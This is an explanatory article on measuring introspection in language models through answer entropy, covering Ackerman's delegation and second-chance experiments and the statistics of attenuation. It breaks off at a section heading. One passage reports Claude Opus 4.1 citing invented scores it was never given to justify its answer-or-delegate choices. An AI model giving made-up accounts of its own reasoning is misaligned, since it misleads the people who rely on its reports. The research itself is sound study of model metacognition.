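# Low-entropy answers and the measurement of introspection in language models

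## What confidence, introspection and entropy mean here

A large language model writes text one piece at a time, computing at each step how likely each possible next piece is. It tends to answer factual questions in the same fluent tone whether the answer is right or wrong. Since at least 2022, researchers have asked whether a model also estimates how likely its answer is to be right, and whether it can act on that estimate, for instance by declining to answer or leaving the question to someone better informed. Some papers call this introspection, while others call it metacognition, the psychologist's word for monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report no consensus on what metacognition means for a language model.

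Testing for such an ability requires questions on which the model's uncertainty varies, because a model that is equally sure of everything has no reason to treat one question differently from another. It also requires a measure of uncertainty for each question, usually the entropy of the model's answer. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, let models either answer a question or hand it to a teammate, and correlated their choices with entropy. A model that answers multiple-choice questions immediately usually meets both requirements. They are harder to meet when the model reasons at length before answering or the questions call for free text.

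### From a question to an entropy

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The tokens pass through layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers (the activations) into another. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Each resulting number is a token probability, the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

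When a prompt gives a question with options A to D and ends in "Answer:", an experimenter can read the probabilities of the four letters at that point, ignore the rest of the vocabulary, and rescale the four to sum to 1. If the letters' scores are 2.64, 1.39, 0 and 0, their exponentials are about 14, 4, 1 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with options numbered 1 to 4. Not every company releases token probabilities, so for three of Anthropic's smaller Claude models, Ackerman asked each question repeatedly and used each letter's share of the replies instead.

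Entropy turns the four probabilities into one number:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is measured in bits. In the example, the 0.70 contributes 0.36 bits, the 0.20 contributes 0.46 and each 0.05 contributes 0.22, for a total of about 1.26 bits. If the model is nearly certain, with probabilities of 0.997, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001, the entropy falls to about 0.03 bits. The maximum for four options is 2 bits, when each has a probability of 0.25, and the minimum is zero, when one option has a probability of 1.

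Entropy depends on the probabilities of all the options, not just the most likely one. A model that puts 0.70 on A and 0.30 on B has an entropy of 0.88 bits, whereas one that puts 0.70 on A and 0.10 on each of the other three has an entropy of 1.36 bits. Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If the correct option is C and the model puts 0.997 on A, the entropy is still 0.03 bits.

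Ordinary software outside the network then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The sampling temperature changes the probabilities by dividing every score before the softmax. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At temperature 2 the first example flattens to roughly 0.48, 0.26, 0.13 and 0.13, and at 0.5 it sharpens to about 0.92, 0.07, 0.005 and 0.005. At temperature 0 the software takes the most likely token. Sampling at temperature 1 doesn't guarantee varied answers, because a model that gives A a probability of 0.997 will produce another letter only about three times in a thousand.

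### Thinking mode

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This setting is called thinking mode, and the text a model generates between the question and its final answer is called the reasoning trace. According to *HyperThink* (2026), developers typically use reinforcement learning to train models to reason this way. The trace is usually much longer than the final answer.

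The same model can often run with thinking on or off. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B both ways on 1,319 school mathematics problems. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the two modes were equally accurate, averaging 744 tokens with thinking and 153 without. With a limit of 256, thinking mode scored 18.0% and direct mode 87.5%, mostly because 98.6% of the thinking responses hit the limit before they finished.

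By the time the model answers, the trace is part of its input and so affects the entropy of the answer. If the trace ends with "so it must be B", the token B will have a probability close to 1, however long the trace switched between B and D before that. An entropy computed at that point is a conditional answer entropy, which describes the answer given one particular trace, whereas the marginal answer entropy covers all the traces the model might have written.

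Turning thinking "off" can also mean different things. A model in the direct mode may still reason step by step in its reply, as *HyperThink* points out, unless it is prompted to answer with only a letter. Inserting an empty trace to suppress thinking can also give different results from switching the mode off. In tests on images and video, *S1Arena-MM* (2026) found that several current open models, including Gemma 4, were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate with an empty trace than with thinking off.

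### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be good in two largely independent ways. One is calibration, which means that confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model gives a hundred answers with 70% confidence, seventy should be correct. Researchers usually measure miscalibration by expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bands of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band.

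Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model gives two right answers with confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers with confidence 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has higher confidence in three of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random confidence scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

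A model that reports 70% on every question and gets 70% of them right has perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence is accurate on average and useless for picking out the errors. Something close to this turns up in practice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three confidence signals whose calibration errors all lay between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. Yet accuracy varied with confidence far more for a signal based on consensus in the model's behaviour than for confidence stated in words: on the paper's measure of this, called resolution, the first scored more than twice as high. (The pooled calibration figures come from somewhat different sets of questions for each signal, which weakens the comparison a little.)

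Discrimination is the more relevant property for a test of introspection, because a model deciding whether to answer or pass needs to rank questions by confidence but doesn't need accurate percentages. Discrimination is also easier to compare across kinds of confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for this reason, since models often state confidence on a skewed scale and agreement among a handful of sampled answers can take only a few values. Published AUROC values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, according to the review in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026).

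Poor calibration is also easier to repair. Kumaran and colleagues divided GPT-4o's scores by a constant, which is the same as changing the temperature. They chose the constant, 4.1, that brought confidence closest to accuracy on a separate set of questions. Dividing by 4.1 would change the near-certain example above from 0.997 on A to 0.64 on A and 0.12 on each of the other options, so the raw probabilities were far too extreme. After the correction, the calibration error was 0.046 and the AUROC was 0.90. Kumaran and colleagues treat the AUROC as unaffected by the rescaling, which is exactly true for questions with two options, although with four the ranking of questions by confidence can shift slightly.

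### What counts as introspection

Introspection here means a model's use of information about its own internal state that the question alone does not supply. Anyone could guess that a question about the patch notes of an old video game is hard, so a model that declines to answer it for that reason is not introspecting. Topic, length and similar features that let an outsider guess the difficulty are surface cues, and a test of introspection has to rule them out.

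Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of knowing one's own states that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example. A person knows that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it from outward signs.

Researchers disagree about what a machine must do to count as introspecting. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report counts if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Someone who reads a thermometer and reports having a fever satisfies it, even though anyone else in the room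 could have read the same thermometer. Their own definition requires a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less.

They tested the difference using sampling temperature. Four models from OpenAI and Google wrote a sentence at temperatures between 0 and 2, then judged whether their own temperature had been high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. In a further comparison, the models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance. This is good evidence that the models based their reports on the text. It is weaker evidence about confidence, because temperature is applied by sampling software outside the network, while any sense of how likely an answer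 is to be right would have to arise inside it.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, finds the definition of Song and colleagues more compelling than the lightweight one. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require that the model have privileged access and also represent something *about* its own representations, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold would be right every time without monitoring anything in their sense. The working definition here requires only privileged access, so a model could satisfy it and still fail their stricter test. This definition covers decisions as well as reports, because a model can act on its uncertainty without describing it.

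The evidence is mixed even on privileged access. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the same record of the first model's behaviour. In another experiment, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

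### Token probabilities as a stand-in

A model can't consult its token probabilities directly because they are computed after the final layer. The software draws one token from them, and only that token goes back in as input for the next step. Ackerman notes that the model may instead have access to an upstream correlate of the probabilities, a quantity in the earlier layers that varies with them. The tests are meant to detect this kind of internal confidence signal. Researchers use entropy as a proxy for it because they can often read the output probabilities without examining the model's internals.

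Kumaran and colleagues fitted simple linear predictors to the activations of one model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, just before it answered. The predictors accounted for 58% of the variance in the rescaled token-probability confidence and 39% of the variance in the confidence the model stated when asked separately. Each kind of confidence contained information the other lacked, but neither added much to the information in the activations. This suggests that token probabilities capture only part of that information. However, a successful predictor shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

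A test that correlates decisions with entropy therefore assumes three links:

1. An internal signal exists: some quantity inside the model tracks how likely its answer is to be right.
2. Entropy reflects that signal, so that it is higher on the questions where the signal is weak.
3. Behaviour uses the signal when the model decides whether to answer.

If we assume for simplicity that the relations are linear and that entropy and the decision are related only through the signal, the correlation between entropy and the decision is the correlation between entropy and the signal multiplied by the correlation between the signal and the decision. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the experimenter would observe a correlation of 0.48. If the correlation between entropy and the signal drops to 0.1, the observed correlation drops to 0.06, even though the model relies on its signal as much as before.

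So a null result can come from a failure at any step in the chain, and we can't tell which step from the number alone. For example, the signal may be absent when the test is run. Kumaran and colleagues found almost no trace of confidence when they applied linear predictors to Gemma's activations at the end of the question, before the answer options, though it became readable later.

A model may also have a confidence signal that its behaviour does not reflect. The same team told models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma seemed unable to do this. It abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The team then tried 20 paraphrases. Thirteen produced abstention rates above 80% at the highest threshold, and with the most effective one, Gemma's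 abstentions did follow its confidence. The team chose that paraphrase for how often Gemma abstained, not for how well its abstentions matched its confidence, so the selection does not explain the match.

Finally, entropy may fail to reflect a signal that the model uses. Ackerman suspected this of models in thinking mode, whose answers had so little entropy that there was hardly any variance to correlate. He reported no entropy results for short free-text answers, because a model can word one answer in many ways and there is no fixed list of options to sum over. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before computing entropy, is one attempt to supply such a list.

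## The delegation experiment in which both problems appeared

One paragraph of Ackerman's paper mentions both the near-zero entropy in thinking mode and the missing entropy for short answers. He released the paper in September 2025, revised it in January 2026 and presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The paper reports two experiments, the Delegate Game and the Second Chance Game, on 17 models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

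Neither game relies on what a model says about itself. Language models learn from human writing, so a model can produce a convincing statement of confidence just by predicting what a person would say. Ackerman adapted a method from animal psychology, where researchers can't use self-reports. They let an animal decline a trial and check whether it declines when it is uncertain.

### How the Delegate Game works

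The game has three steps:

1. Baseline test: the model answers every question on its own, with no mention of a game. Ackerman's program records whether each answer is right and, for models that supply them, the probabilities of the answer letters.
2. First phase: the prompt contains a record of 50 other questions from the same set, which the model and a simulated teammate answered separately. The record includes whether the teammate got each one right, but gives the model no score of its own.
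3. Second phase: the model sees a new question and either answers it or passes it to the teammate by replying "T". Its instructions are to get as many right answers as possible for the team.

If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should pass on the questions where its own chance of being right is below 40% and answer the rest. To do this, it has to distinguish between questions by its chance of getting them right, but it doesn't have to state a confidence level. Using only its average accuracy, it could do no better than always answering or always passing.

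### Four sets of questions

The questions came from two public collections. Ackerman used 447 questions from GPQA, which contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and a random 500 from SimpleQA, which contains factual questions with short answers.

An earlier write-up of the project on an internet forum, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, explains why the number of question sets grew from two to four. Eight of the 11 models tested at that stage were more accurate on the GPQA questions they chose to answer than random selection would explain, but this was true of only two models on SimpleQA. The two sets differ in both the kind of knowledge they require and the format of the answer, so either difference could have caused the gap. Each set was therefore produced in both formats, with Claude Opus 4 writing the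 wrong options for the SimpleQA questions.

| Kind of question | Multiple choice | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Science, 447 questions | GPQA | GPSA |
| Facts, 500 questions | SimpleMC | SimpleQA |

In the final paper, which uses a different measure, neither difference was statistically significant (P = 0.32 for the kind of question and 0.08 for the format).

Scoring a multiple-choice answer only takes a comparison of letters. For short answers, a program first looked for a match with the reference answer, ignoring trivial differences in the text. If there was none, three other language models judged whether the answer was right. They were drawn from Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Flash and DeepSeek Chat, excluding any model from the same company as the one under test. Ackerman dropped questions on which the judges didn't reach a consensus, as well as those that a model declined to answer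 at baseline. Models usually explained these refusals by saying they didn't know, but he doesn't count that as introspection.

The questions were hard enough to leave room for doubt. Average accuracy across the models was 48% on the multiple-choice sets and 22.8% on the short-answer sets.

### Removing the surface cues

To separate introspection from surface cues, Ackerman uses partial correlation, which removes the part of a relationship that other variables explain. With one surface cue, the formula is

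r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

where x is the entropy at baseline, y is the decision to delegate and z is the cue. Suppose entropy and delegation correlate at 0.5, and the length of the question correlates at 0.4 with entropy and 0.5 with delegation. The partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.2) / √(0.84 × 0.75), or about 0.38. With several cues, the calculation first predicts x and y from all the cues together and then correlates what is left over.

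The cues included question length and the percentage of characters that aren't letters. For the science questions, Ackerman added the field and human-rated difficulty, and for the factual questions, he added the topic and the type of answer. When a model's token probabilities were available, he also asked it what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer. The model chose from a list of ranges, and he averaged their midpoints, weighted by the probability the model gave each range.

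The last control, the model's guess about other people, could also remove some of the introspection, because that guess may depend partly on an internal signal of how easily the model can produce the answer. Controlling for the other cues may not be enough, since nobody can list everything that makes a question look hard. Ackerman acknowledges this, and he can't exclude the possibility that developers trained some models using information about which types of question they get wrong.

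### Correctness and entropy as measures

Ackerman correlated the models' decisions with two measures. The first, available for every model and all four question sets, was whether the model had answered the same question correctly at baseline. Many models showed a significant relationship, but few showed one on all four sets, and the largest partial correlation was 0.3. More recent models did better, and this trend was significant on every set except SimpleMC.

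He calls this measure conservative because a model can score well only if it has access to an internal confidence signal, the signal distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and the model uses the signal sensibly in the game. The second requirement was a serious obstacle, since the probability of the top answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a wrong answer at baseline and then chooses to answer that question in the game. Its decision matches its confidence, but the correctness measure counts the decision as a mistake. The measure also counts it as a mistake when a model guesses correctly at baseline with low confidence and then delegates.

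The second measure replaces correctness with the entropy of the answer at baseline, so it doesn't penalise a model for being confidently wrong. Ackerman therefore considers entropy more sensitive, and describes it as unaffected by the quality of the signal. That is true if "quality" means how well the signal predicts the right answer, but the measure still works only if entropy tracks the signal and varies between questions.

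Most of the models with token probabilities showed significant correlations on both multiple-choice sets, the highest being nearly 0.5. Newer models again tended to show stronger correlations, and results did not differ significantly between science and factual questions (P = 0.59). Ackerman sees this as evidence that an internal signal exists and that token probabilities are a reasonable proxy for it.

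The rise from 0.3 to nearly 0.5 doesn't directly compare the two measures, because the entropy results cover fewer models and only half the question sets. Ackerman also treats the maximum possible correlation as 1, which makes 0.5 look a little further from the maximum than it is. Entropy varies continuously, while the decision is either to answer or to delegate, and a correlation between two such variables normally can't reach 1. If entropy followed a bell curve and a model delegated exactly the more uncertain half of the questions, the correlation would be about 0.8.

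### Why the correlations were modest

One explanation is that some models don't like to delegate, whatever their confidence. Almost all of them delegated more to a better teammate, so they had taken in the record from the first phase. Yet some were very reluctant to hand over a question even when the teammate had got everything right. Ackerman measures this bias as

FPR × a − FNR × (1 − a)

where a is the teammate's accuracy, FPR is the share of questions the model answered despite getting them wrong at baseline, and FNR is the share it delegated despite getting them right. With a teammate who is right 70% of the time, an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.1 give a score of 0.18. A positive score means the model delegates too little. The score can't separate a reluctance to delegate from poor calibration, so for models with token probabilities he used a second version that compares the model's top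 probability with the teammate's accuracy.

OpenAI's models had the strongest bias towards answering. Ackerman tested four of them on two collections in two formats each, and they leaned significantly towards answering in all but one of these tests. GPT-5 had the most extreme bias, which he thinks may well explain its weak results. When a model answers nearly every question, its decisions vary little, and this limits a correlation in the same way as a lack of variation in entropy. Ackerman suspects that training with human feedback caused the bias in these models.

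Entropy measured in the baseline test may also be a poor guide to a model's confidence during the game. When models chose to answer, their answers differed from their baseline answers nearly 30% of the time, although nothing in the game called for a different answer. Excluding the questions whose answers changed reduced the newer models' advantage but didn't eliminate it.

A model may also have a signal but fail to use it properly. Claude Opus 4.1 did poorly, and when the prompt didn't require a single-letter answer, it gave reasons for its decisions unprompted. In three of these explanations, the kind of self-report the game was meant to avoid, it gave its first-phase score as 22%, 64% and 36%, though it had received no score. It delegated after stating 22% and answered after stating 64%, as if it had adjusted the score to suit the decision.

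Finally, models used surface cues, often badly. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, with models delegating types of question they were good at. For example, several models delegated factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those at baseline. Together, the cues, including the estimate of how many people would know the answer, often predicted delegation at least as well as entropy or correctness did.

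A model that delegated the right questions could raise the team's accuracy above both its own and its teammate's. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the only model to do this, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

### Simpler designs and a stricter one

Ackerman also tried the much easier method of asking the models with token probabilities how confident they were. Compared with decisions in the game, the stated ratings were mostly more strongly related to surface cues and, in most cases, less strongly related to baseline entropy. So the game seems to measure whatever entropy reflects better than self-report does.

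He also tried a game without a teammate, in which a right answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point, and the model could pass. The results were broadly similar, but passing depended more than delegating did on how hard the question looked for people in general (a difference in AUROC of 0.07, P = 0.0046). Passing also seemed to follow entropy less closely, though this difference fell just short of significance.

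A more basic objection applies to the multiple-choice version of the main game, where the letters A to D and "T" are all candidates for the model's next token. A model that is unsure of the answer might give all four letters low scores, which could make "T" the most likely token even if the model doesn't use its uncertainty to make a decision. Suppose "T" always has a score of 2. If A has a score of 5 and the other letters 0, the softmax gives "T" a probability of about 5%. If all four letters have a score of 1.5, "T" rises to 29% and becomes the most likely token.

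Ackerman responded with a version in which the model first says only whether it will answer or delegate. If it chooses to answer, it sees the question again and answers it. He ran this on some of the models that had done well in the main game. The correlations with entropy were smaller but generally persisted. They may have shrunk because competition between tokens explained part of the original result, or because, as Ackerman suggests, the awkward format confused the models. Either way, competition can't account for the whole effect. Even so, Singh and colleagues argue that behavioural evidence alone can never establish strong claims about introspection.

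### Thinking mode and short answers

Ackerman briefly notes that models seemed to do worse in thinking mode and that "even at temperature 1.0 they tend to return very low-entropy responses", which left little variance to correlate. Temperature 1.0 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they were already concentrated on one answer when the model came to respond.

He concludes only that the models had settled on a highly certain answer by the time they gave it, and that this "doesn't necessarily indicate the lack of an internal confidence signal" before that point. He also doesn't claim to have found such a signal in thinking mode. Low entropy at the end of a trace doesn't show how uncertain the model was earlier, so a weak correlation is little evidence about whether the model can introspect.

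A strong correlation in thinking mode would also have been hard to interpret. If the model reasons before deciding whether to delegate, it can attempt the question in its trace, notice that the attempt is going badly, and delegate for that reason. Anyone reading the trace could notice this too. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, found something similar when they asked reasoning models how confident they were about mathematics problems. The models tried to solve the problems, which bypassed the self-knowledge the researchers wanted to measure.

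Ackerman shows entropy results only for the multiple-choice sets, because defining entropy for the variable responses to short-answer questions "is not straightforward". The date of a software update, for example, could be written "May 16, 2011" or "16 May 2011", and some answers to the science questions were several sentences long.

Token probabilities exist for these answers too, but they describe one wording at a time. Ackerman averaged them over the tokens of some of Grok 3's short answers. The average was 0.74 for the date "May 16, 2011" and 0.29 for the name "Francisco Tamburini", which answered a different question. In the game, Grok delegated both questions but included the answers it would have given. The date was the same, but the name was now "Carlos Thays". Ackerman reports that Grok's answers were generally more consistent when their baseline probability was higher. The average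 is therefore informative, but it isn't an entropy, because it doesn't show how the remaining probability was divided among other answers.

The two gaps have different consequences. In thinking mode, the measured result was weak, but the conditions made a strong result very unlikely. The experiment did not measure entropy for short answers, so the only evidence there is the correlations with correctness. These were not statistically significantly weaker than on the multiple-choice sets, so they give no reason to think that introspection disappears without answer options.

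### The Second Chance Game

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer, which is different from knowing that it can answer. The forum report compares the game to retaking an old test with a sheet that shows which questions you got wrong, but not what you wrote. For each question, you would see what answer comes to mind and choose a different one if the sheet marks the question as wrong.

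The model sees a question from the baseline test, without its earlier answer, and a message that the answer was incorrect and it should choose a different one. A model that can anticipate what it would say should avoid that answer every time. Some answers will change just because the prompt is different, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the model read that its response had been "lost in transmission" and that it should choose again. The score is the increase in the rate of changed answers over the neutral version, divided by the largest increase possible. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% when told they were incorrect, its score is 30/80, or 0.375. The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have.

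A model could also raise its score without anticipating anything. It could choose at random, choose an option it considers implausible, or somehow make its choices noisier. Ackerman checked for these with three tests:

- Accuracy: on questions the model got wrong at baseline, a model choosing at random would be right no more often than chance.
- Second choice: a model that avoids only its first answer should tend to move to the option that ranked second at baseline. One that picks implausible options would not.
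- Entropy: if the model adds noise, the entropy of its answers should be higher in the game than at baseline.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers more often and passed all three tests on both multiple-choice sets. The entropy test is the least decisive because the unusual prompt could raise a model's entropy even if the model does anticipate its answers.

Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, appear in the summary table with thinking both on and off:

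| Model | Thinking | Set | More changes than neutral | Accuracy test | Second-choice test | Entropy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | on | GPQA | yes | pass | fail | – |
| Flash | on | SimpleMC | yes | pass | fail | – |
| Flash | off | GPQA | yes | pass | pass | fail |
| Flash | off | SimpleMC | yes | pass | pass | fail |
| Flash Lite | on | GPQA | yes | pass | fail | – |
| Flash Lite | on | SimpleMC | yes | pass | fail | – |
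| Flash Lite | off | GPQA | yes | pass | pass | pass |
| Flash Lite | off | SimpleMC | no | – | – | – |

With thinking on, both models failed the second-choice test on both sets. With thinking off, they passed it wherever they had changed their answers more often than in the neutral version. Taken at face value, this suggests that with thinking on, the models may have been picking implausible options.

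The low entropy of their answers is another possible explanation, though this is an inference and not a finding of the paper. If a model in thinking mode gives its first answer a probability of 0.997 at baseline, the other three letters share the remaining 0.003. Which of them ranks second may be almost arbitrary, and may have nothing to do with which answer the model seriously considered while reasoning. The model could then anticipate its first answer, move to the next most plausible one, and still fail the test.

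The increase in changed answers doesn't depend on entropy, and both models showed it on both sets with thinking on. But it isn't good evidence of introspection in that setting, because a model can work out its answer in the trace, assume it gave the same answer before, and choose another. It would be reading its own text, which an outside observer could also do.

### Which providers supply token probabilities

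Repeating the thinking-mode tests on newer models requires token probabilities (usually requested as "logprobs", their logarithms) for an answer that follows a reasoning trace. Ackerman's second-choice test on the two Gemini models needed them, so Google evidently supplied them for those models at the time. Neither GPT-5 nor any of the Claude models he tested returned them.

OpenAI's service has rejected requests for log probabilities from several reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although some received probabilities from GPT-5.1. Researchers also can't always turn reasoning off for comparison. According to OpenAI's guide to its current models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot.

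DeepSeek's support for logprobs is less clear. Apidog's *DeepSeek API*, a copy of the company's older documentation, lists them among the features that its reasoning model doesn't support. The current documentation, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, no longer lists them as unsupported, but it doesn't say that they work. It does list temperature as unsupported. Users can set it in thinking mode, but it has no effect, so an experimenter couldn't choose a temperature of 1.0, as Ackerman did.

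A reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, confirms that Google's OpenAI-compatible API doesn't yet support logprobs for Gemini. This doesn't establish what Google's own interface returns for its current models.

Researchers who run an open model on their own computers don't have this problem, since they can read the probabilities at any point in the trace. With a closed model, researchers can instead ask each question many times and count the answers, as Ackerman did for three of the Claude models. In thinking mode, however, every repetition produces a new trace. The counts estimate the marginal answer entropy, whereas token probabilities after a single trace give the entropy conditional on that trace, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

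## When little variation in entropy hides a relationship

Ackerman attributes the weak correlations in thinking mode to a lack of variance in entropy. That explanation is incomplete, because low variance doesn't weaken a correlation on its own. The correlation between entropy x and the decision y is

r = cov(x, y) / (SD(x) × SD(y))

Here SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their average, and cov is the covariance, which measures how much two variables rise and fall together. Suppose four questions have entropies of 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.6 bits without thinking, and a tenth of those values with thinking. If the decisions stay the same, the covariance and SD(x) both fall to a tenth of their previous values. The two reductions cancel, so r and its P value do not change.

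If reasoning shrank every question's entropy by the same factor and the measurements were exact, the test would work as well in thinking mode as outside it. Low variance in entropy hides a relationship only when something else that affects the numbers does not shrink too.

### Noise that stays the same size

In the simplest example, a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.997 on one question and 0.9997 on another, and a program that stores probabilities to two decimal places rounds both to 1.00. The calculated entropy is then zero for both questions, although the model was ten times as likely to give a different answer to the first as to the second. Estimating entropy from repeated answers can produce the same kind of tie. A model that gives A a probability of 0.997 will answer A in all 20 repetitions about 94% of the time, and the estimated entropy is then zero.

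A few stray values can obscure a relationship even more. For example, a reasoning trace might hit a length limit and produce an oddly formatted answer, giving the question an entropy of 1 bit for a reason unrelated to the model's confidence. If one question in a hundred gets a stray value like this, which is four or five in a set of 447, those questions alone add noise with an SD of about 0.1 bits. The entropy of a near-certain answer is about 0.03 bits.

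High values can make the result fragile even when they are genuine. Suppose 440 questions have an entropy of zero and seven have an entropy of 1 bit, and the model delegates 132 of the 440. If it also delegates five of the seven, the correlation is 0.11, which is statistically significant. If it delegates three of the seven instead, a change of only two decisions out of 447, the correlation is 0.03, which is not significant.

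Noise in the model's scores behaves differently, because the softmax compresses it along with the entropy. If one option's score is 2 above three equal rivals, the entropy is 1.32 bits, and raising or lowering the lead by 0.5 changes it to 1.03 or 1.61. If the lead is 7, the entropy is 0.031 bits, and the same change gives only 0.020 or 0.049. How much the noise hides a relationship therefore depends on where the noise comes from, which can't be inferred from low entropy alone.

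### How noise lowers a correlation

Psychologists have studied this problem for more than a century. Classical test theory, their standard framework, treats each measured value as a true value plus an error. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, defines reliability as the share of the total variance that comes from the true values:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

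The "true" value of entropy is what an error-free measurement would give, not the model's real confidence, which entropy may reflect well or badly.

If the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other, they don't change the covariance on average, but they do widen the SDs. Writing T for true values, the observed correlation is therefore

r(observed) = cov(T(x), T(y)) / (SD(x) × SD(y))

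This equals the true correlation multiplied by SD(T)/SD for each variable. Each of those ratios is the square root of a reliability, so

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

This weakening is called attenuation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, the noise in entropy has an SD of 0.1 bits, and the decisions contain no noise. If the true entropies have an SD of 0.5 bits, the reliability of the measured entropies is 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, and the observed correlation is 0.49. If the SD of the true entropies falls to 0.05 bits and the noise stays the same, the reliability is 0.0025/0.0125, or 0.2, and the observed correlation is 0.22. If the noise had also fallen to a tenth of its original SD, the observed correlation would still be 0.49.

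The table extends the example. Its last column gives the statistical power for 447 questions at the usual 5% threshold. Power is the chance that a study finds a significant result when the relationship exists.

| SD of true entropy (bits) | Reliability | Observed correlation | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.49 | over 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | over 99% |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.22 | over 99% |
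| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 54% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 18% |

Low variance in entropy therefore does not explain every null result. Even when four-fifths of the variance in measured entropy is noise, a test with 447 questions would almost always detect a true correlation of 0.5. The test would start to miss that correlation only if the true entropies varied much less than the noise. Less noise is enough to hide a weaker correlation. If the true correlation is 0.3 and 96% of the variance is noise (a reliability of 0.04), the test has a power of about 24%.

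Controlling for surface cues can make the problem worse. Suppose the cues explain half of the true variance in entropy but none of the noise. When the true SD is 0.05 bits, removing that half lowers the reliability of the remaining scores from 0.20 to 0.11. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) describes a similar effect in psychology, where researchers often subtract a person's baseline score to isolate the process they care about. The subtraction removes real differences between people, so measurement error makes up a larger share of the variance that remains.

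### Why a robust effect can be a poor ranking

Hedge and colleagues tested students twice, about three weeks apart, on seven well-known tasks. One was the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour. This effect is so robust that a large replication project found it in every attempt. Yet the reliability of the behavioural measures averaged only 0.45. The tasks showed the effect in nearly everyone but did not consistently rank people by its size.

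Experimenters had favoured these tasks partly because people respond to them in similar ways. When people differ little, an average effect is easy to detect but individuals are hard to rank reliably. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* shows the same trade-off in simulations, where increasing the differences between people raised reliability but reduced the standardised size of the average effect.

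Krajcsi resolves the apparent paradox by separating two meanings of reliability. Absolute reliability is the amount of noise, while relative reliability compares that noise with the true differences between people. Noise with a spread of 30 milliseconds is large if people differ by 5 milliseconds and small if they differ by 200.

The same distinction applies to questions for a language model. An experimenter could measure entropy to within a few hundredths of a bit and establish that it falls in thinking mode, yet be unable to rank the questions by entropy. Repeating the experiment doesn't establish relative reliability either. Ackerman reran the Delegate Game for some models with different random seeds, which changed both the tested questions and the teammate's record, and obtained qualitatively the same correlations with correctness. This stability doesn't show how closely a second measurement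 of a single question's entropy would match the first.

### Range restriction

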